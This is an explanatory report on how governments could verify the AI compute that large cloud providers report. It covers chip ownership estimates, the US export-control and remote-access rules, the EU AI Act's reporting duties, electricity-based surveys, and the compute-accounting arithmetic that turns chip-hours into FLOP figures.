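# Verifying the compute use that large AI cloud providers report to governments

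## What governments want to know, and why a few companies hold the answer

Developers train and run advanced AI systems on large numbers of specialised chips, and a handful of companies own most of those chips. Some governments have asked these companies to report how much computing they do and for whom, or have drafted rules that would require it. Verifying such a report means comparing its figures with other evidence, such as billing records, electricity use and chip deliveries. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all rely on companies' self-reported figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them.

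Compute is the computational work that chips do. An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculations, such as a data-centre GPU or Google's TPU. A cluster is a group of accelerators, sometimes tens of thousands, linked by a fast network so that they can work on one job. A compute provider is a company that runs accelerators and makes them available to customers or to its own AI teams. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, preferred this term to "cloud company" because it includes firms such as Meta that mostly supply themselves. Their definition excludes services that only offer access to a finished model.

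Computing work is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as an addition or multiplication, in the number format that computers use for fractions. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Governments have written both measures into rules. According to Ansari, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while US Executive Order 14110, which a later order revoked in January 2025, covered clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 Gbit/s. A cluster exactly at the US computing threshold would reach the EU threshold in 10⁵ seconds, or about 28 hours, at its peak rate, and in just under three days at 40 per cent of that rate.

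### Installed, provisioned and used compute

No cluster runs at its peak rate for long, so the question "how much compute does this company have?" has at least three correct answers. In an invented example, a provider has 1,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, over a 30-day month.

| Quantity | What it covers | Amount in the month |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | All 1,000 accelerators at peak rate | 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
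| Provisioned compute | The 800 accelerators allocated to someone, at peak rate | 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Used compute | What those 800 actually calculated, at 40 per cent of peak | 0.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

The provider would bill for the middle row as 576,000 accelerator-hours (800 accelerators for 720 hours). The 40 per cent is the utilisation, the share of the accelerators' peak rate that a workload achieves.

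An official who mistook the installed figure for work done would overstate the month's calculations threefold. One who relied on the used figure to estimate how large a job the site could host next month would miss two-thirds of its capacity. Trends can mislead too, because if better software raises utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent, used compute rises by a quarter even with no new chips.

The number of chips a company owns also differs from the number it is running, because companies buy chips before they have the power to run them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates who owns and uses the world's AI chips, estimates that CoreWeave, the largest of the newer companies that specialise in renting out accelerators, owned the equivalent of about 852,000 Nvidia H100s, a common accelerator, at the end of 2025 and had about 781,000 of them running. Epoch AI modelled the difference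 from CoreWeave's spending plans and an assumed lag of about five weeks between purchase and installation. It also published an informal estimate that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold worldwide by the end of 2025 and 16 million were in operation, assuming that chips take three months to come into service.

### Four reasons to ask

A government might want compute figures to spot very large training runs, enforce export controls, produce national statistics or check an international agreement. Each purpose needs a different quantity and a different level of accuracy. The accuracy levels suggested here are inferences from how a government would use the figures, not official standards.

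For training runs, governments want to know how much compute, in FLOP, one developer used for one job, added up across providers if the developer split the work. Rough figures are usually enough. Frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, according to the research that Ansari cites, so a twofold error equals half a year of growth. If a provider overstated or understated a run of 10²⁶ FLOP fivefold, the reported figure would still be above the 10²⁵ threshold. Only runs close to the threshold need more precise figures. Speed may matter more than precision, since a figure that arrives after the developer has finished the model is too late for governments to ask questions during training.

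Export controls govern chips and who gets to use them, so a government enforcing them needs to know how many accelerators of each model are installed, where they are, and who holds them. Counting the FLOP they perform is of little help, because a chip in a forbidden place breaches the rule even when it is switched off. The count of chips has to be close to exact. Epoch AI's list of smuggling reports includes an allegation that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had ordered from Nvidia. Rounding a national total would hide a gap of that size. As of early 2026, US controls allowed Chinese companies to rent leading chips abroad, so a government that wanted to track these rentals would also need the accelerator-hours provisioned to each customer and the customer's real identity.

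Errors matter less in national statistics. Heim and colleagues argue that aggregated, anonymised usage data would help governments see how compute is distributed and decide who lacks it. For that, a government wants totals of all three quantities, defined the same way every year. If every year's total is 15 per cent too low, the growth rate is still correct. Changing the measure does more damage, as Epoch AI's figures show. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the same chips' peak rate of 8-bit operations grew only 2.6-fold. The larger number also depends on a model of how chips perform, and the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) notes that one leading chip, tested on a real AI model, delivered about half the throughput that Epoch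 AI had calculated for it.

An international agreement is the hardest case. What inspectors must measure depends on what states promise. A cap on training runs requires measuring the compute used, while a cap on hardware requires measuring the compute installed, and Ansari describes proposals of both kinds. The accuracy inspectors need depends on how much a cheating state could do with the compute they miss. Suppose a country declares 5 million accelerators with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each, and inspectors can confirm the count to within 1 per cent (invented numbers again). One per cent is 50,000 accelerators. At 40 per cent utilisation, these could complete a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in under six days, and the agreement might forbid a run of that size. In Ansari's assessment, the tools a treaty would most need, such as meters on the chip itself and cryptographic proof of what a developer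 trained, are also the least mature.

### Who owns the chips

Whatever their purpose, governments direct the question to a few companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes over 70 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025 to five American firms: Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle. Their joint share rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025 in Epoch AI's quarterly series. Google alone holds about a quarter of the world's AI compute, the equivalent of some 5 million H100s. Its own TPUs account for almost 4 million of those (interval 3.1 to 4.5 million).

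These ownership figures are outsiders' estimates, and they are less certain than a figure like 71 per cent suggests. Epoch AI's own newsletter put the five companies' share at "about two-thirds". To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI starts with the revenue that Nvidia and other chip designers disclose, divides it among customers with the help of analysts' estimates, and checks the result against the customers' capital spending. Nvidia has said that its top few customers account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue, but it does not publish a breakdown by company. The evidence for Oracle before 2025 is limited. Epoch AI also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, though it thinks these are few.

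The unit of measurement also introduces error. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines an H100-equivalent by the peak rate of 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measure ignores memory and software, which can matter more than peak rate once a model is in service. None of these errors seems likely to change the basic finding that computing power is concentrated in a few companies. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* supports that finding with a different kind of count, citing an Oxford University report in which nine companies control about 70 per cent of the market for AI computing hubs.

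China's share is less certain. In the ownership estimates, Chinese companies hold just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and capacity rented abroad. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US controls. Including those chips, out of 20 million sold worldwide, would raise the Chinese share to between 7 and 13 per cent. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports a later Epoch AI estimate, based mainly on customs records, that puts China at about 10 per cent and the US at 72 per cent of the compute acquired since 2022.

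Owning chips and using them are different things. Of the five big owners, Oracle mainly rents its AI chips out. Amazon, Microsoft and Google do this on a large scale too, but they also run AI laboratories and products of their own, and Epoch AI says it cannot tell which of these takes the most. Meta has no cloud division and mainly uses its chips itself, for model development and for ranking content and advertisements. On the other side of the market, OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly everything. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for five leading developers in December 2025:

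| Developer | Capacity (median, H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent interval | Main source of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rented, chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rented, chiefly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
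| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Mostly its own |

Epoch AI calls this compute "use", but the table is in H100-equivalents, which measure capacity, so its figures are closer to what the earlier example called provisioned compute. The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of all the chips sold by then. A government that questioned only the leading developers would not learn about most of the world's AI compute.

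The estimate for Google DeepMind has the widest interval because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between its laboratory, its products and its cloud customers. Epoch AI earlier guessed informally that DeepMind had slightly under half of Google's total; the newer median is about a third of the 5 million chips Google owns. Google could determine the actual share from its own records. Companies also rent capacity to one another, so two could each report the same accelerators in good faith. SpaceX built its data centres for its own models but now rents part of them to Anthropic and Google, and Microsoft rents capacity from smaller providers and passes it on to its own customers.

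### What a provider can see

A provider can know a good deal about what its customers are doing without reading their code or data. Providers already keep records for billing, capacity planning and service agreements. These cover which accelerators a customer had and for how many hours, how the network connected them, how much power they drew and how much traffic passed between them. Heim and colleagues argue that a provider can probably use these records to work out two things that matter to a regulator: what type of job the customer ran, such as large-scale training or running a finished model, and how much compute the job consumed.

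The evidence for the first is encouraging. Ansari reports that classifiers using signals like these have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. But nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their workloads, and accuracy falls when a customer splits training across several providers, each of which sees only its own part.

Without access to code and data, a provider cannot verify other facts, such as what kind of data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing", in which the hardware lets a customer prove such a fact without revealing anything else, may eventually help, but they present it as a topic for further research.

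The paper also distinguishes several provider roles that debates about reporting tend to conflate. Record keeping means collecting and retaining selected information about customers and their usage. Verification means checking something, such as who a customer is or whether a declared training run matches the compute consumed. Reporting means giving information to the authorities because a law requires it. Providers can also secure models against theft and enforce rules by cutting off access. A provider can keep thorough records without reporting anything, and Heim and colleagues think this is often the right arrangement, with disclosure only when an authority has legal grounds to ask. But they see a case for proactive reports on very large training runs.

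In that scheme the provider verifies its customer. A government that relies on the provider's totals has to verify the provider as well, which is harder when the provider and customer are the same company. When Anthropic rents accelerators from Google, both firms have a record of the deal and opposite interests in the size of the bill, so an auditor can compare the invoice with the payment. But Google holds the only records of the accelerators it assigns to DeepMind. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its usage internal, and the ownership figures show how much compute would go unchecked if internal use were exempt.

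## Which reporting duties exist, and what they count

None of the main reporting rules that the US and the EU had adopted or proposed by December 2026 requires a compute provider to report its total compute use. The rules cover other quantities, such as the chips a supplier shipped, the electricity a data centre drew, or the size of a single training run. A government can use any of these to estimate total use itself.

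It is harder to say whether any government already has the total, because ministries can ask companies for it in confidence. China's industry ministry publishes national computing totals, but in FLOP/s, which measures capacity rather than work done.

American export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. A chip that can do 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second has a TPP of 16,000, and so does a chip that can do 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying by the bit length stops a chip from looking twice as powerful when its rate is quoted for numbers half as long. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips. It measures installed capacity, so it is the same whether the chips are busy or switched off.

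Eight rules and proposals come nearest to a compute report:

| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | What it counts | Period and frequency | Verification | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US proposal on AI models and clusters (September 2024) | Model developers and cluster owners | Training run above 10²⁶ operations, or cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second | Compute for single runs; peak rate of clusters | Quarterly, looking six months ahead | Company's own answers to official questions | Never final; President revoked the underlying order |
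| US proposal on foreign cloud customers (January 2024) | US cloud companies | Any foreign customer; extra report for some AI training | Customers and certain training runs | Yearly certificate, plus reports of events | Provider checks the customer | Not final when the AI order fell in January 2025 |
| US Data Center Validated End User scheme (October 2024) | Approved data-centre operators | Official approval | Chips | Half-yearly | Inventory logs and site reviews | Removed November 2026 |
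| US remote-access rule, monthly reports | Suppliers to US-owned recipients in five countries | Covered advanced chips and servers | Chips and their TPP | Each month | Seller reports the buyer's purchases | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| EU AI Act notification | Model developers | 10²⁵ FLOP in training | Compute for one model | Within two weeks of reaching the threshold | Developer's own figure | In force |
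| US Form EIA-872 | About 1,400 respondents | 1 MW of IT capacity | Electricity | Yearly | Self-reported | Proposed |
| EU data-centre reporting | Data-centre operators | 500 kW of IT power | Electricity, plus an indicator of server capacity | Yearly, for the previous calendar year | Self-reported | In force |
| US bill H.R. 9183 | Operators of AI data centres | Above 50 MW | Environmental impacts | Yearly | Self-reported; penalties for not filing | In committee |

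### Rules that count operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, came closest to asking for compute figures in September 2024, when it proposed a rule to carry out Executive Order 14110. A US company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it was training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, if it was acquiring or holding a cluster with a peak rate above 10²⁰ operations per second, or if it planned to do either within six months. The bureau kept the order's threshold for a cluster's peak rate but raised the network speed used to define a cluster from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. Companies would then have answered questions about their training plans, the security of their models and the results of safety tests.

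The model threshold concerns compute used and the cluster threshold concerns installed capacity, but neither would have required a provider to report its total use or capacity. A provider with twenty separate clusters, each just under the cluster threshold, would have had no cluster to report, although together they could do almost 2 × 10²¹ operations per second. The same provider could also have hosted thousands of training runs below the model threshold without reporting any of them.

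The cluster threshold was also ambiguous, because it counted "operations" without specifying their bit length. An H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so the threshold is roughly 50,000 H100s if 8-bit operations count and 100,000 if only 16-bit ones do.

The proposal lost its basis when President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and the bureau never issued a final rule. But it had run a pilot survey earlier in 2024, so it may hold some companies' answers.

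The Commerce Department had proposed a different duty in January 2024, for American companies that rent out computing infrastructure. They would have had to verify the identity of their foreign customers, certify each year that they had a system for doing so, and report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Officials would have learned from these reports who was behind some of the largest jobs, but not how many accelerator-hours were sold to everyone else. The identity checks rested partly on an executive order from January 2021, so they kept some of their legal basis when the AI order was revoked, but the department had not made them final by then.

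In the EU, the AI Act does give officials a compute figure. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has reached, or will reach, the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, and its technical documentation must state the computing resources used in training. The figure measures compute used and is in the right unit, FLOP, but it covers one model at a time and comes from the developer. Companies that rent out accelerators have no such duty for their customers' models, and the figure excludes compute used to run finished models for users.

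### An inventory of chips that the US has dropped

In October 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created a status called Data Center Validated End User. The bureau would approve a trusted data-centre operator in advance, and suppliers could then ship advanced chips to it without seeking a licence each time. In return the operator had to keep inventory logs and report every six months. An inventory counts the chips on hand at a given date, which is a good starting point for estimating installed compute but does not show how heavily the chips were used.

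The bureau made the scheme more complex in January 2025 through the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide chip licensing system issued in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule divided approved operators into "universal" ones, which could build in many countries, and "national" ones. According to the regulations as they appeared in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces trade rules, a universal operator had to give the bureau 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries or building in a new one. Operators from favoured countries also could not place more than 25 per cent of their total capacity outside those countries.

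To calculate the denominator for that cap, the operator had to add up the TPP of every covered chip that it, its parents and its subsidiaries owned worldwide. With a hypothetical total of 1 billion TPP, it could have placed 250 million TPP, or about 15,600 H100s, outside the favoured countries. No other rule in the table would have required a company to calculate a worldwide capacity figure of this kind. The total would have excluded rented chips, and the regulation used "total AI computing power" to mean capacity, not use.

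The AI Diffusion Rule also used TPP to set smaller suppliers' duties. JD Supra, which republishes law firms' notes, lists 18 favoured places, including the US, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. For certain shipments, the recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips or rent out access to them outside that group. If the shipment exceeded 253 million TPP, the bureau had to receive the certificate before the first export.

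The government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and in November 2026 the Commerce bureau formally rescinded it, along with the Data Center Validated End User scheme. A general scheme for validated end users remains in place.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) created new reporting duties, which are now the most important ones in the US for tracking chips abroad. Before the rule, Chinese companies could rent abroad the advanced chips that US controls kept them from buying, and the rule is meant to stop this. The bureau announced it on 15 November, and it took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so companies must already obey it, although the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027.

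A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The bureau will consider applications case by case.

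#### How much is 12 million TPP?

This threshold equals the capacity of about 750 Nvidia H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is low compared with the cluster threshold proposed in 2024, which was 67 to 133 times as high, depending on the bit length. The law firm WilmerHale's client note *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that even the AI Diffusion Rule let companies export more than twice this amount without a licence as a small order.

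A customer that stayed at the limit could do little frontier training. At 40 per cent utilisation and 16-bit precision, 750 H100s would take a little over a year to complete 10²⁵ FLOP. The same chips could still run trained models for many users.

Because TPP measures capacity, the limit depends on how much compute is provisioned, not how much is used. A Chinese company that rents 700 H100s for a full year gets about 6 million accelerator-hours and stays below the limit. Renting 800 for one afternoon provides only a few thousand accelerator-hours but exceeds the limit as the rule is written.

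Summaries of the rule also differ on whose access counts. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes access for "a company" from a restricted country, while WilmerHale refers to access for such "companies". Suppose ten unrelated Chinese firms each rent 100 H100s at one data centre. Each firm has 1.6 million TPP, far below the limit, but together they have 16 million. The data centre's operator would want to know which reading the bureau will enforce.

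#### Linked data centres

The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer between them. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Two linked sites with 400 H100s each for the same restricted customer would have 12.8 million TPP between them and need a licence, but neither would need one if the sites were separate.

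Large cloud companies often build their sites to share work in this way, so much of a provider's network could count as one data centre under the definition. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the compute that serves restricted customers from the rest, and that the industry use the comment period to comment on both the threshold and the aggregation method.

The definition is based on the provider's network, not the customer's total use. A company that rents 400 H100s from each of two providers with no connection between them would apparently stay under the limit at both. The workload classifiers that Ansari describes also miss use that is split between providers.

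#### What suppliers and data centres must ask

The controls depend on what the supplier "knows", which in export law includes being aware that something is highly probable. A supplier therefore has to ask the data centre about its customers, in particular whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the supplier must also be able to produce this information.

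The firms give slightly different accounts of what follows if the data centre will not or cannot answer. Holland & Knight and WilmerHale write that the rule presumes the supplier knows of a forbidden use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) calls the refusal a "red flag" that the supplier must resolve before the deal goes ahead. The practical result is probably the same, since a supplier that ships without resolving the flag would struggle to claim ignorance.

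A license may also be needed when a company from an unrestricted country rents the chips and uses them to train or supply models for a Chinese company. So the data centre has to know who its customer's customers are, at least when they are buying models, and few billing systems would hold that information.

The duties continue after delivery. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that a data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers must get its own licence if it later takes on a restricted customer above the limit, and that suppliers must warn buyers of this. American-run data centres abroad are not exempt. Operators that were already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.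 The rule does not define "significant" here, though WilmerHale and A&O Shearman both expect it to mean more than 12 million TPP.

The preamble to the rule contains another test, based on a share of compute. The Commerce bureau claims that an older control has always applied when a restricted company is a data centre's only remote user, or takes more than half of its "total compute". That term could mean the compute installed, provisioned or used. The invented provider has 1,000 accelerators and has allocated 800 of them. A customer renting 450 has 45 per cent of the installed compute and 56 per cent of the provisioned compute, and it might account for less than half of the compute used if its jobs run inefficiently. The bureau advises companies that have broken the older control to report themselves, so the choice of denominator could determine whether a company has a violation to report.

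These requirements produce customer records that the bureau can request, but no regular report. In Heim and colleagues' terms, the rule imposes verification and record keeping on suppliers and data centres, with very little reporting.

#### What the monthly reports contain

The one regular report comes from a different part of the rule. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. They do not need one if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the US, provided that monthly reports are filed. A US cloud company building in Malaysia would normally use this exclusion.

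According to the National Law Review, each report names the parties to the transaction, their ultimate parents, the final destination and any additional end users. It also gives the chip's export-control classification, product name, stock number and TPP, along with the quantity and date. Reports are due on the first business day of the following month, so a company that ships chips on the last day of a month must report them almost immediately.

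None of these items measures compute use. An official can multiply the quantity by the TPP to get the capacity delivered, so a shipment of 10,000 accelerators of 16,000 TPP each adds 160 million TPP to the recipient's total. The report would be the same if those accelerators sat in a warehouse for the next six months. The reports also count chips delivered, whereas the abolished scheme's half-yearly inventory counted chips held. A sum of the monthly deliveries will therefore leave out everything installed before 19 November 2026 and will not fall when the operator retires a chip. The reports don't cover American companies' data centres in the US, or in most of the other countries where they build.

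Lawyers disagree about who must file. Morrison Foerster, WilmerHale and A&O Shearman all put the duty on the company making the shipment, while Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts it on the American recipient. The first reading suits verification better, because officials can compare the seller's delivery records with the buyer's account. That advantage disappears when a company ships servers from the US to its own subsidiary, since supplier and recipient then belong to the same group. The same problem arose with Google's internal use of its own accelerators.

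#### The exception for recommender systems

A data centre can give a Chinese company more than 12 million TPP without a licence if the company uses it only for a "commercial recommender system", which online shops and social networks use to rank products, posts or videos. The bureau says ranking does not pose the same threat to national security. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for that purpose, and anything that generates text, images, audio, video or software does not qualify.

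Anyone who relies on this exception must submit an online report to the bureau. The report covers the purpose of the computing, not the amount, and is hard to check. Workload classifiers can detect AI training, but companies also train recommender systems, often on the same accelerators they could use for a language model. To confirm that a customer did nothing else, the provider would need to know more about the job than its billing and network records are likely to show.

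#### Does the bureau have the power to do this?

Congress gave the Commerce bureau authority over exports of goods, software and technology. A Chinese company that rents a chip in Malaysia receives none of these. WilmerHale quotes the bureau's past advice to companies that, for this reason, its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity. The firm adds that the bureau had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended the law to cloud access. Congress has not passed the bill, and a court might ask why the bureau supported it if existing law was enough.

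The bureau calls the rule "a logical extension of existing controls". The rule attaches the licence to the hardware and treats a switch from a permitted use to a forbidden one as a new transfer of that hardware within the country. This reasoning seems most convincing for new shipments, where a supplier sends a chip across a border and knows what it is for, and least convincing for a foreign data centre that bought its chips long ago and signs up another customer without moving any hardware. WilmerHale also notes that the rule does not identify the prohibition that the 90-day licences are supposed to lift. Morrison Foerster calls some of the bureau's claims about earlier data-centre deals "contestable".

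The Bureau of Industry and Security states in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of a split between agencies.

The monthly reports look less vulnerable to legal challenge than the remote-access limit. They are attached to a licence for shipping chips to particular countries, which export controls ordinarily cover, so a court could strike down the limit and leave the reports in place.

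### Rules that count electricity

Energy and environmental agencies collect data for different reasons, and their rules cover many data centres that export controls do not, including those inside the US. The Energy Information Administration, the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, has proposed Form EIA-872, a yearly survey of data centres with at least 1 MW of IT capacity (the power available to the computing equipment). The agency expects about 1,400 respondents and ran pilot surveys in 2026.

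The agency's previous attempt at a survey of this kind failed. In early 2024 it obtained emergency clearance from the White House budget office to question cryptocurrency miners, who also run large halls of specialised chips. A Texas trade association and the mining company Riot Platforms sued, arguing that there was no emergency and that the agency had skipped the normal period for public comment. A federal judge temporarily halted the survey in February, and in a settlement a week later the agency agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had received. The court never decided whether the agency may collect such data, so the episode mostly shows the risk of rushing a survey. Form EIA-872 is going through the normal, slower procedure.

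The EU's energy-efficiency law already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kW of installed IT power to report by 15 May each year on the previous calendar year. The required figures include electricity use, water use and an indicator called "ICT capacity for servers". Operators calculate this indicator by adding up performance scores that manufacturers declare for their servers under EU product rules, so it measures what the installed machines could do rather than how much they were used. The benchmark behind the scores tests a server's ordinary processors, memory and storage. It was not designed for accelerators, so the score for a hall full of GPUs may be a poor measure of its capacity for AI.

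Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, which Representative Don Beyer introduced in the US Congress in June 2026. The bill would require operators of AI data centres, or connected groups of them, with a peak load or rated capacity above 50 MW to report each year to the Environmental Protection Agency on the "full range of environmental impacts". The agency would publish the reports, except for confidential business information, and could fine an operator whose report was more than six months late. The bill does not specify the amount of the fine. A 2024 predecessor would have made reporting voluntary.

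The bill is in committee, and a companion bill, S. 4727, is in the Senate. Both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the House by then, which improves the bill's chances there.

The three power thresholds correspond to very different numbers of chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kW at most, so 500 kW supports roughly 400 H100s and 1 MW roughly 800, close to the 750 in the remote-access rule. A 50 MW threshold would correspond to about 39,000. These figures are based on power capacity, whereas the electricity that a data centre reports for a year also depends on how busy it was and how efficient its chips are. Two sites with the same electricity use can therefore have done very different amounts of computing. Utilities and grid operators are collecting similar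 data. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that Texas has proposed a standard contract that requires large customers to disclose their energy and water use and allows audits.

Malaysia already requires companies to file a form at least 30 days before they export advanced AI chips or move them through the country, as the trade ministry's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller* sets out. The rule does not cover chips that stay in Malaysia. Data centres may soon also have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The trade minister announced this requirement in November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA. If the two figures cover the same sites and dates, Malaysian officials could check whether a data centre is drawing enough power to run the chips it has imported, which the American monthly reports do not allow.

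## How a provider turns chip records into a compute figure

A provider's ordinary business records are in chips and hours, so it has to calculate any figure in FLOP. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, set out how to do this, with an eye to American export officials who might one day limit how many operations a foreign cloud company may sell to a customer. They follow the method that Heim and colleagues named compute accounting, and its core is a single multiplication:

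Compute (FLOP) = peak FLOP/s × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators

Three of the four terms come from records that any provider keeps. Utilisation is harder, because not every provider measures it.

| Term | Where the provider finds it | What it can use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Peak FLOP/s | Chip model in the allocation log, plus the manufacturer's specification | No substitute needed |
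| Number of accelerators | Cluster allocation log | Billing record |
| Active seconds | Start and end times in the allocation log | Billed accelerator-hours |
| Utilisation | Counters on the chips, or other monitoring data | A default assumption, or an estimate from power draw |

After calculating the compute for each job, the provider adds up each customer's jobs and compares the total with the accelerator-hours it billed. This comparison can reveal a job missing from the total but not a wrong utilisation figure, because the customer pays the same whether a chip is busy or idle.

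Suppose a customer rents 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, for 90 days (invented numbers). Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so the chips could perform 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed. At 40 per cent utilisation, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵. The table shows the total at other utilisation rates, and with the doubled peak rate that manufacturers quote for "sparse" calculation, in which a chip skips some of the zeros.

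| Utilisation | Ordinary peak rate (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | Sparse peak rate (2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 40 per cent | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50 per cent | 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The largest figure is more than three times the smallest, yet the invoice is for 21.6 million accelerator-hours in every case.

### Operations the model needs and operations the chips perform

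Two engineers can measure the same job correctly and still get different compute figures, because one may count the operations the model mathematically needs and the other may count the operations the chips perform.

Developers usually estimate the first number from the size of the model. A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It contains billions of parameters, which are the numbers it learns during training. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Training on that token takes about six, because working out how to correct the parameters takes roughly four more. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

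Chips often perform more operations than training strictly requires, because developers commonly discard some intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when needed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example in which a data-centre operator declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, although this "recomputation" has raised the true number of operations to 1.5 × 10²⁵.

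That 1.5-fold gap is illustrative and probably high. Repeating the whole forward calculation once adds two operations to the original six, an increase of a third. In Google's 2022 paper on its PaLM language model, measured utilisation was 46 per cent counting the operations the model needed and 58 per cent counting those the chips performed, a gap of about a quarter. Even with a gap of a third, the choice of count would determine whether the 100-billion-parameter model above exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its total would be 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP counting the operations it needed and 1.2 × 10²⁵ counting those the chips performed.

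Engineers call the two measures model FLOP utilisation and hardware FLOP utilisation. A provider can measure the hardware version from its own equipment, but Scher and Thiergart point out that the model version requires knowing how many tokens the job processed, which the customer knows. So a provider's report and a developer's declaration will tend to differ even if both are honest. But an official who accepts any gap up to 1.5-fold as recomputation leaves room for cheating. In the 90-day example, a third of the 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations could be repeated work, or they could have gone into training an undeclared second model with about 10²⁵ FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats duplicated operations as a problem that compute accounting has to solve, and outlines options.

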